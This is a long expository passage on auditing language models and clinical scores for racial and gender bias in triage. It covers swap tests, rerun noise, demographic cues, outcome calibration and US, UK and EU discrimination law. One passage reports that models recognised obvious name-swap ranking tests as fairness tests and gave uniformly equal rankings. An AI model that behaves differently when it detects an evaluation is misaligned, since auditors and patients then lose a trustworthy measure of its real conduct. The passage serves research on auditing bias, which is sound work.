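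Six differences remained after a narrower correction, applied within a single configuration, and all favoured Black patients. For example, with reasoning switched on, a DeepSeek model offered Black men an opioid 10 percentage points more often than white men.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

A swap test's main result is almost impossible to interpret without knowing how much the model's answers vary when the same case is rerun. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Instability Floors* by giving a model 16 invented cases. The model worked through each case in stages, from assigning an urgency level to prescribing and writing up the visit. They ran each case ten times with identical wording and compared each run with every other.

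The model's yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7% of those comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for the drug question, and the model may have interpreted it differently each time. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no obvious relation to a model's size or maker. A fixed threshold, such as the 5% that Young and Matthews used in their gender audit, will therefore be too strict for some models and too lenient for others.

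Most of the noise came from borderline cases. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, all ten runs agreed. Always choosing the most probable token stopped the variation in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own machine, but a model on a commercial service still varied. A majority vote of five runs removed 39% of the main model's noise.

It is tempting to conclude that a model is fair if a swap changes no more answers than a re-run does. Bellibatlu and colleagues show algebraically why this is wrong. Suppose a model gives an opioid with probability p when the patient is white and q when the patient is Black. The chance that two independent runs of the white version disagree is 2p(1 − p), and for the Black version it is 2q(1 − q). The chance that one run of each version disagrees is

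p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average of the two re-run rates + (p − q)²

The model's bias is p − q, but the formula squares it. If p is 50% and q is 40%, the re-run rates are 50% and 48%, which average 49%. The squared bias adds only one percentage point, so changing the stated group changes the answer 50% of the time. Re-running the white version also changes the answer 50% of the time, so an auditor who compared these two rates would see nothing wrong.

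The direction of the changes reveals the bias easily. Among 1,000 pairs, the answers would differ in about 500. Only the white patient would get the opioid in 300 of these, and only the Black patient in 200, a split that chance would almost never produce. This is why the two-to-one split in the direction of DeepSeek's changes in the gender audit was better evidence than the number of changes. Counting directions can still miss a bias that favors one group for some illnesses and the other group for others.

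The same reasoning applies to the pain audit, where changing the patient's group and the seed together typically changed about half a percentage point more answers than a re-run did. For a yes-or-no decision, the excess could be that small even if the model's probabilities shifted by about 7 percentage points. The closeness of the two rates therefore adds little support to the audit's conclusions, which rest on the average differences it measured.

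### Different cues for the same group

The result of a swap test also depends on how the auditor signals the patient's group. In the pain audit, one model rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's when names were the only cue. Young and Matthews had given each group two names, and nearly all of the difference came from one of the white men, Greg Baker. The other groups' pain scored 0.13 points higher on average than his, but only 0.01 points higher than that of the other white man, Todd Walsh. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker might have reported a bias against white men.

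Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested the problem on a much larger scale. They gave three models 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, pay or the law. The health questions describe a symptom and ask, for example, whether to see a doctor. The researchers signalled that the user was Black or white by stating it, giving a first name, including an earlier conversation with the user, or rewriting the question in African American English.

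The researchers tested three models on three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues led to opposite results about which racial group did better, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. When the researchers used the most common direction across cues as the reference, a test using only one cue contradicted it 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The most common direction isn't necessarily correct, and with so many prompts even tiny differences become statistically significant. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced ratios close to 1, while the larger differences tended to come from dialect and from stating race outright.

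A model may also fail to infer the patient's group from a cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time if the prompt stated their race. It identified only 9 to 36% of them from names, depending on the list of names, and under 2% from earlier conversations. So a test that changes only the name may find no bias partly because the model didn't connect the name with a group.

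However, a model can disadvantage a group without identifying it. OLMo 2, a small open model, never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet its answers varied more with dialect than those of the other two models. Tonneau and colleagues found that the reading level of the text helped predict the models' answers in all nine combinations. Dialect acts as a proxy here, and a model can respond to it without containing any association with race. Testing should therefore cover the cues that will appear in real use, such as dialect and spelling if patients type their own messages.

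### Rating patients and ranking them

Emergency departments compare patients to decide who goes first, but most audits show the model one patient at a time. A 2026 study by Lukk suggests this difference may matter. In decisions about charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests individually but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave five models profiles that differed only in the applicant's name and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. The reversal did not appear, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. This is weak reassurance for triage, because the ranking test there could reliably detect only shifts of about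 0.23 places or more in a list of four, and the largest penalty in the charity study was 0.067 places.

The models ranked all four applicants in a list as equal every time when their profiles differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models answered that it was a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. An obvious swap test can therefore produce a perfect result that is no evidence of how the model ranks real patients. Vohra and Ravikiran got their useful results from lists in which the applicants also differed in quality.

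The order of the list had at least as much influence as any name. The person listed first gained 0.11 places, roughly twice the largest effect of race in the rankings, although the estimates are too uncertain to be sure that position mattered more. List order could itself become a proxy for ethnicity if software listed waiting patients alphabetically by surname, because surnames differ between ethnic groups.

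One of the audit's checks also gave a misleading result at first, because the Black and white names in the subset it used were attached to different applications. When the researchers reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the difference was 0.01 once they compared similar applications.

### Why the 2019 score would have passed

The swap test's main limitation is that it misses bias that reaches a score through inputs other than the patient's stated group, and better cues and more runs can't fix this. The 2019 care-management score did not use race, so changing patients' race from Black to white would have changed no scores, and there would have been no re-run noise. Yet Black patients at the threshold had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The bias came from using spending as the target, and it reached the score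 through bills and diagnoses, which a race swap does not change.

A triage model trained on nurses' urgency levels, like the one Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned, can pass in the same way. Those levels probably contain errors that differ by group. Zhang cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which nurses gave the wrong level to about a third of the most urgent patients and were 41% more likely to undertriage Black men than white women.

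Suppose nurses underestimate the urgency of a complaint that is more common in one group. A model trained on their decisions learns to give that complaint a less urgent level, whoever has it, so it can repeat their error without using anyone's race. Changing the patient's stated race leaves the complaint in the note, so the model's answer stays the same.

### Comparing what happens to patients later

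To catch this kind of error, an auditor can compare later health outcomes across groups among patients the model assigned the same triage level. This test is calibration by group with a health outcome as Y, and it revealed the bias in the 2019 score.

In an invented example, a model puts 1,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B at level 3. Swapping the stated group changes none of its answers. Over the next two days, 60 of the patients from group A need critical care, compared with 40 from group B. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 3.9, so it is probably not due to chance. With only 100 patients in each group, counts of 6 and 4 would have given almost no evidence of a difference.

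The next step is to find out which patients account for the difference. Suppose that among patients at level 2, about 20% need critical care, and that the level 3 patients divide like this:

| Patients at level 3 | Number | Later need critical care | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with the complaint that nurses underestimate | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Group A, everyone else | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

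The 100 patients in the top row are as ill as patients at level 2, and the model has undertriaged them. Moving them to level 2 would leave a rate of 4% in both groups.

But the same totals could arise without any undertriage, because each urgency level covers a range of risk. Suppose instead that half of group A's patients at level 3 have an 8% risk of needing critical care and half have a 4% risk, while everyone in group B has a 4% risk. The expected counts are again 60 and 40. An 8% risk is far below a typical level 2 patient's, so level 3 may be correct for everyone. Group A has more patients near the top of the level's range. An auditor should therefore compare patients with similar complaints and vital signs, or use the model's underlying probabilities, which distinguish risk more finely than the five levels do.

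The result also depends on the denominator. The auditor could start from everyone who later needed critical care and count how many the model had placed at level 3 or lower. If there were 300 such patients in group A and 200 in group B, and the 60 and 40 were the only ones placed that low, the model missed 20% of each group and would look fair by this measure. Young and Matthews cite a proof by Chouldechova that if an outcome is more common in one group, a score generally can't be both calibrated and equally prone to error in the two groups. For someone sent to wait with a dangerous illness, the missed share is the more natural measure, but it doesn't show whether the model applies the same standard to both groups.

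A model can also look fair when checked against outcomes even though a swap test finds bias. In the gender audit, DeepSeek gave the woman in a pair the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. Yet when Young and Matthews checked its levels against hospital admission, the calibration gap between men and women was only 0.013. Both results are possible because the bias gave a less urgent level to only about 4 more women than men per 100 pairs, which hardly changes the average outcome at each level. The swap test is much better at finding such a small effect because it compares each case with itself, so differences between the illnesses of real men and women don't affect the result. A hospital that used only one of the two tests would miss problems that the other could find.

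Researchers could also test nurses' levels against outcomes before training a model on them. Romero Milà, Coggan and Fine (2026) compared nurses' decisions with an algorithm's estimate of risk. Disparities between groups were small or absent among patients whom both the nurses and the algorithm rated high risk. That suggests focusing on the less clear-cut cases, where nurses have more room for judgement. The study's projections also suggest that replacing the nurses' levels with the algorithm's could reduce disparities with little effect on how long patients stay.

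### Adding details and checking the harm

The 2026 triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues combined the two approaches. It changed details about patients, as a swap test does, but used patients' outcomes to judge whether the resulting changes in priority were harmful. It found harm from details such as homelessness and frequent visits, but not from race. According to Young and Matthews, substance use and the patient's age also led to harmful changes.

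Outcomes are particularly useful for judging how models respond to details such as homelessness. Some models tend to rate homeless patients as more urgent, which moves other patients down the queue and could harm them, even if it may look kind. We can tell whether it did harm only if we know how ill everyone turned out to be.

The result for race is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out indirect discrimination. A model that lowers the priority of frequent visitors can disadvantage Black patients even if the word "Black" has no effect on it. And because the audit measured the effect of adding a detail, it doesn't show whether the model's original levels were too low for some groups.

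### Outcomes that depend on care

An outcome test can mislead when the outcome depends on the decisions the test is supposed to check, as many hospital outcomes do. Admission, which Young and Matthews used, is a clinician's choice, and so is a transfer to intensive care. If doctors take some patients less seriously, those patients may go home when they should have stayed, and a less urgent triage level will then look right in the records.

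In *Experiences providing care to patients with mental health conditions*, an emergency nurse at a Jerusalem hospital explained that staff often push aside psychiatric patients who visit frequently, and stop taking blood from them, until one day somebody discovers that such a patient is seriously ill. Interviews like this can't establish how common the practice is. But an illness that nobody tests for doesn't appear in the data, and the patient's record of uneventful visits may then seem to justify giving her a low priority next time.

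In the example with 1,000 patients per group, suppose doctors failed to recognise a third of the patients in group A who needed critical care. The records would show 40 cases in group A instead of 60, matching the 40 in the other group, and the model would pass both the outcome test and the swap test. The 2019 study had the same weakness when it counted recorded diagnoses.

Treatment can also distort the comparison. If nurses saw group B's patients sooner, early treatment may have kept some of them out of intensive care. The two groups could then have been equally ill on arrival, and the difference between 60 and 40 could have come from the care they got afterwards. An auditor would be right to think that group A was treated unfairly, but changing the model's urgency levels might not fix that.

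Young and Matthews excluded visits that ended before anyone saw the patient, which is reasonable when a record contains so little information. But patients assigned a less urgent level wait longer and are probably more likely to leave, so an outcome test with this exclusion could miss some of the patients whom undertriage harmed most.

Deaths are harder to overlook because the Boston records used in the gender audit include deaths outside the hospital for up to a year after discharge. A patient who died after doctors wrongly sent them home could still be counted. But death also depends on the quality of care, and it is rare among patients at level 3. If 6 in 1,000 patients in group A died and 4 in 1,000 in group B, an auditor would need about 10,000 patients in each group to get a result as clear as the one for critical care.

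## What the law says about neutral rules with unequal effects

Comparing patients' later health can show that a score treats equally ill people unequally. Whether that is unlawful depends on the country, which group loses out, who brings the complaint and, in the United States, the date. Until July 2026, the US federal health department's regulations barred hospitals from using neutral criteria with racially discriminatory effects. The department has since deleted that provision, but other federal rules and many state laws still apply to some of the same practices.

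### The US, UK and EU tests

In a US disparate-impact case, the complainant or regulator must first show that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The institution must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate goal. Even if it does, the practice is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that goal about as well.

Statutes differ on who has to prove whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. JD Supra's *The Department of Justice's Final Rule Eliminates Liability for Disparate Impact Discrimination*, which concerns universities, says the institution has to show that there was none. In employment cases, the worker has to identify one.

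Britain's test is in section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, and the EU's test for race is in article 2 of Directive 2000/43/EC.

| | US disparate impact | UK, section 19 | EU, article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal effect | A neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group | A provision, criterion or practice puts the group, and the claimant, at a particular disadvantage | A neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage |
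| Justification | The practice is necessary to a legitimate goal | It is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | It has a legitimate aim, and the means are appropriate and necessary |
| Alternatives | A separate step | Part of proportionality | Part of necessity |

None of these tests requires proof that anyone intended the harm. The European tests have no separate step for considering alternatives, but a measure is hard to justify as necessary or proportionate if a less harmful one would have worked just as well.

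The laws differ more in whom they protect. Directive 2000/43/EC applies to health care but covers only racial and ethnic origin. Another directive covers sex discrimination in services. The EU's equality directives do not cover disability or age outside employment, but national law often does. Section 19 covers race, sex, disability and age, among other characteristics.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants don't have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group. Older and ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The ruling would help a patient challenging a spending score, since nobody has established what causes the $1,801 spending gap. The employer could still defeat an individual's claim by showing that the claimant failed for an unrelated reason, such as not finishing the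 test.

### Applying the tests to the spending score

Whether a rule appears to disadvantage a group depends on which patients one compares. In hiring cases, US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate is suspicious if it falls below four fifths of the highest group's rate. At the hospital in the 2019 study, about 4.5% of Black patient-years and 2.8% of white ones were above the threshold for automatic identification. Because the rate for Black patients was higher, the four-fifths rule would not treat it as suspicious.

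The disadvantage appears only when equally ill patients are compared. This is surely the right comparison for a programme that exists to help sick people. But a complainant needs the hospital's health records to make that comparison, and few patients could get them.

The hospital's best justification for using the score is financial. The hospital shares the cost when patients turn out more expensive than expected, and the score forecasts cost accurately. If its aim is instead to prevent emergencies or help the patients with the greatest needs, it has to explain why total cost is a good way to identify patients for either purpose. British courts do not accept saving money as a legitimate aim by itself, although a hospital may pursue other aims within a budget.

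A retrained model counts as evidence when the two sides argue about whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues trained to predict chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group and found avoidable costs almost as well as the cost model. It therefore looks like such an alternative for a hospital trying to prevent emergencies, but it was noticeably worse at forecasting total bills. The two sides would probably argue mostly about what the programme was for.

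A hospital could also object that it buys its score and cannot retrain it. This is partly fair, but the hospital could reorder patients within the existing score bands or ask the seller for a different target. The manufacturer's own test, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients, makes it hard to argue that such a change was impractical. Since October 2019, a hospital would also have trouble claiming it had not been told of the problem.

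### New York's letter to UnitedHealth

On 25 October 2019, the day the study came out in print, New York's Department of Financial Services and Department of Health wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group. They asserted that discriminatory results were unlawful in New York whether or not anyone intended them.

They told the company to investigate immediately and to stop using Impact Pro unless it could show that the program was not discriminatory. They also told it to stop using any other data analytics program that it could not show to be free of racially disparate effects. This put the burden of proof on the company from the start, whereas in an ordinary disparate-impact case the complainant must first prove the unequal effect.

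The company replied that the cost model was highly predictive of cost, which addressed only whether using the model was justified. It did not dispute that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, or explain why a different target would not work. Neither regulator appears to have published a finding, penalty or settlement, so the case produced no ruling on whether using a cost score breaks New York law.

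### Section 1557 and decision support tools

The main federal law on discrimination in health care is Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. It covers nearly every US hospital because it applies to any provider that Medicare pays, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) points out.

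In 2024 the health department added a regulation on what it calls patient care decision support tools, section 92.210 of title 45 of the federal code. Its text, in the government's online edition of the code, eCFR, has a general ban and two duties:

- A hospital must not discriminate through the use of such tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs "that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age, or disability".
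- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from the tool's use.

The ban took effect on 5 July 2024 and the duties on 1 May 2025. The definition of a tool covers anything, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, so it includes a paper flowchart and a language model.

The duties depend on a tool's inputs, so they are poorly suited to addressing label bias. DLA Piper observed that the rule did not directly address implicit bias, which it considers the source of much of the bias in health care AI.

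The 2019 score would probably still have triggered the duties, but only because its inputs included age and sex. Once a hospital has identified a tool on that ground, the regulation requires it to mitigate "the risk of discrimination resulting from the tool's use". Those words don't limit the risk to age or sex, so on a natural reading the hospital would have to address the racial disparity too. If the developer removed age and sex, the duties would no longer apply, although the racial disparity would probably remain. The regulation thus gives developers a reason to remove such inputs, which does little to correct a biased target.

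The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained how it would apply the regulation in a January 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). To identify risky tools, hospitals could read the published research, ask vendors about inputs, or check whether a tool's output varies with the patient's recorded race, sex or age. The last option is a swap test, which the spending score would have passed for race.

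Some of the letter's other advice applies more broadly. One example is the pulse oximeter, a device that clips to a finger and can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin. An oximeter has no input for race, yet the office wrote that hospitals might have to mitigate the risk by training staff to look for other signs of breathing trouble. If the regulation covers an oximeter, it is hard to see why it would not cover a spending score. The office also suggested auditing tools in real use and letting staff override them. An audit that compared the health of patients with the same score would have found the 2019 disparity.

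Whether a hospital's effort is reasonable depends on its size and resources, what it could have known about the tool, what the developer told it, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. The office would also consider whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended. Optum's complaint that a health system had used its cost model incorrectly would therefore count against the hospital.

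The letter dates from the last days of the Biden administration. In January 2026, the HHS Office for Civil Rights disavowed several older documents, but not the letter, in *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026). This is weak evidence that the present leadership agrees with the letter. The regulation binds hospitals whether or not the leadership agrees.

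### What the court struck down and what the department deleted

In *Tennessee v. Kennedy* (October 2025), a federal court in Mississippi vacated parts of the 2024 rule, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the affected provisions that HHS listed in its June 2026 Federal Register notice. HHS confirmed that the provisions the court left alone remain in force and said it would continue to enforce the rule's protections on race, national origin, age, disability and other aspects of sex discrimination.

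The change that matters for proxies was to the regulations under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. For decades, the health department's Title VI regulations had also barred criteria "which have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination", and this wording was still in the eCFR in June 2026. A final rule of 24 July 2026 removed that provision with immediate effect.

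According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, the rule also removed hospitals' duty to overcome the effects of any past discrimination, and a permission to give special consideration to race to reach groups that a programme served badly. The Department of Justice (2025) had already cut back its own Title VI regulations the previous December.

The July rule amended only the Title VI regulations, but it also weakens Section 1557. Section 1557's regulation has no racial effects test of its own. It requires hospitals to obey the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations (eCFR, *Discrimination prohibited*), and the department has now deleted the most useful one. Under the regulation, these specific prohibitions do not limit its general ban on discrimination, so a complainant could argue that the general ban still covers unequal effects. Rosenbaum (2026), an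 emerita professor of health law at George Washington University, calls disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557's design. But the department reads Title VI as covering only intentional discrimination, so it is unlikely to read Section 1557 more broadly in complaints about race.

Patients can't easily enforce these rules themselves if the department doesn't. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, and several lower courts have applied the same limit to racial claims under Section 1557.

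| Complaint against a US hospital | Position after July 2026 | Who can pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional racial discrimination | Unlawful under Title VI and Section 1557 | The health department and patients |
| Racial disparate impact, Title VI | No longer in the department's regulations | Nobody |
| Racial disparate impact, Section 1557 | Open to dispute | The department, which seems unlikely to, and patients, with poor prospects |
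| Failure to identify or mitigate risk, section 92.210 | In force | The health department |
| Unequal effects on disabled or older people | Separate regulations, which the July rule did not amend | The health department and, in some cases, patients |
| Disparate impact, state law | In force in some states | State agencies and, in some states, patients |

So a neutral triage rule may now be easier to challenge for its effect on disabled patients than for its effect on Black patients. The 2025 letter gives the example of a flowchart for rationing emergency care that screens out people with disabilities because it does not assess them individually.

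Unequal effects can still help to prove intent. HHS announced that it would consider statistical disparities along with other evidence when investigating intentional discrimination. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* describes disparate impact as a key tool under *Arlington Heights*. That 1977 Supreme Court ruling lets courts infer intent from circumstances such as the size of the effect and the history of the challenged decision.

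A ban on intentional discrimination would rarely prohibit a biased target. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that knowing about a harmful effect is not enough to prove intent, and that the decision-maker must have acted at least partly because of that effect. A hospital that kept its cost score after reading the 2019 study would most likely have done so to save money or trouble, despite the effect on Black patients.

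The health department issued its rule without first inviting public comment, which could give opponents an argument in court. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026), in *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated*, expected a legal challenge to the Education Department's parallel rule for that reason. No suit against the health department's rule appears to have been reported so far.

### The department's reasons and its critics

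HHS justified the change by arguing that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination, so regulations about effects went beyond the statute. It also argued that holding hospitals liable for statistical disparities gave them an incentive to make decisions by race. Paula Stannard, who directs the department's civil rights office, said it would not press hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic." HHS also cited constitutional concerns and the cost of compliance in the rule, according to LeadingAge.

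Rosenbaum had attacked the legal argument when the Justice Department used it in December 2025. She wrote that the statute bans "discrimination" without mentioning intent, and that the officials who wrote the first regulations under it understood it to cover neutral policies with discriminatory effects. Her history supports the old regulations, but the case law helps her less. In *Sandoval*, the Supreme Court treated it as settled that the statute's own ban covers only intentional discrimination, and it assumed, without deciding, that regulations could go further.

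Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House Education and Workforce Committee, argued in *Ranking Member Scott Statement on ED and HHS Eliminating Disparate Impact Provisions* that a policy's effect is often much easier to prove than the intent behind it. He gave the use of AI in maternity care as an example of an apparently colour-blind practice that could worsen existing disparities. His argument is especially strong for label bias, because the developers of a cost score may not have intended to disadvantage anyone, and then even a complete record of their emails and code would show no such intent.

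The department's worry about sorting patients by race applies to some repairs for biased algorithms but not to others. Changing the target from spending to illness does not require race as an input. A hospital that made this change to avoid liability would be measuring need better for patients of every race. The race-aware timetable that Samorani and colleagues designed, however, uses each patient's race to decide who waits. A US hospital that adopted it now would risk a complaint of intentional discrimination, and it could no longer cite the deleted permission to give race special consideration. An effects test that allowed only race-neutral alternatives would have met much of the department's objection and still covered the 2019 score.

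### State law and transparency

A patient's protection from a biased proxy now depends heavily on which state she lives in. State disparate-impact laws remain enforceable, and a growing number of states have laws or regulations aimed at disparate impact from AI, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). California bans discrimination in state-funded programmes, including through practices with a discriminatory effect, and lets individuals sue to stop it. Since January 2025 it has also barred health insurers from using AI that discriminates directly or indirectly when they review whether treatment is medically necessary. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated decision tools.

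All of these laws are easier to use if the hospital knows what its software predicts. A federal rule of January 2024 required makers of certified health-record software to give hospitals basic facts about the predictive tools they supplied with it. These included the value the tool produces, whether its inputs include characteristics such as race, and how the developer tested its accuracy and fairness. A hospital reading this description of a cost score would have learned that "risk" meant expected spending.

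In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, saying they burdened software makers. Section 92.210 would still require a hospital to make reasonable efforts to find out a tool's inputs, but the vendor would have less obligation to disclose them. A large hospital could insist on the information in its contract, but a small clinic probably could not.

### Triage under the EU AI Act

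The EU regulates the tools as well as their effects. Annex III of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists emergency healthcare patient triage as a high-risk use of AI. It also lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care. That category could cover a care-management score in a public health system.

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Article 10 also requires the provider to state what the training data are assumed to measure, and to examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The provider of a cost score would have to state that it treats spending as a measure of need, and the provider of a triage model trained on nurses' levels would have to state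 that it treats those levels as a measure of urgency. An inspector could then test these assumptions. No general US rule requires providers to state them.

The Act originally applied these duties to triage systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses listed in Annex III and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Triage software can fall into both categories, so a hospital or vendor should check whether the postponement applies to its system before relying on the 2026 date. Directive 2000/43/EC applies in the meantime because it covers any neutral practice, whether or not it involves AI.

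### Who answers for a general-purpose model

A US hospital that uses a language model for triage is the first party responsible for discrimination. The HHS Office for Civil Rights wrote in its 2025 letter that it regulates how health care providers use tools, while other agencies regulate the tools themselves. The regulation makes no exception for models built by others. If a nurse pastes a note into a general-purpose chatbot and uses the answer to set an ESI level, the hospital has probably used a decision support tool.

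The duties to identify and mitigate risk would usually apply too, because triage notes normally give the patient's age and sex. It is less clear whether they would apply to a note without those details. A misspelling or a remark that a patient is "insisting" on her pain can change a model's answer, but neither is an input that measures race or sex in any ordinary sense. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

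Section 1557 is harder to apply to the vendor that adapts a model for hospitals, or to the developer that trained it, unless they receive federal health money themselves. New York's regulators had authority over UnitedHealth because it was an insurer as well as the parent of the company selling the score. A firm that sells only software may be accountable mainly to its customers, under whatever its contracts promise about testing and bias. The Food and Drug Administration regulates some clinical software as medical devices, but its approval process is mainly about safety and effectiveness.

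EU law spreads responsibility more widely. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical information about the models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them. A company that turns such a model into a triage product becomes the provider of a high-risk system. So does a hospital that uses a general-purpose system for triage when the developer did not intend that use, because article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose in this way. A hospital that uses a general-purpose chatbot for triage could therefore have more legal duties than one that buys a finished triage product.

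In Britain, a public hospital cannot use a vendor's trade secrets as an excuse for not checking software for bias. NHS hospitals have the same equality duty as the police force in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force had breached this duty by using facial recognition software without checking it for racial or sex bias. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, and the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that the force still had to do what it reasonably could to find out.

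A person who asks ChatGPT Health at home whether to go to the emergency department has no hospital to hold responsible. Section 1557 would cover OpenAI only if the service received federal health funding, which seems unlikely for a free consumer product. The user would otherwise have to rely on consumer protection law, product liability or a state civil rights law, and would first have to discover that someone else with the same symptoms got different advice.
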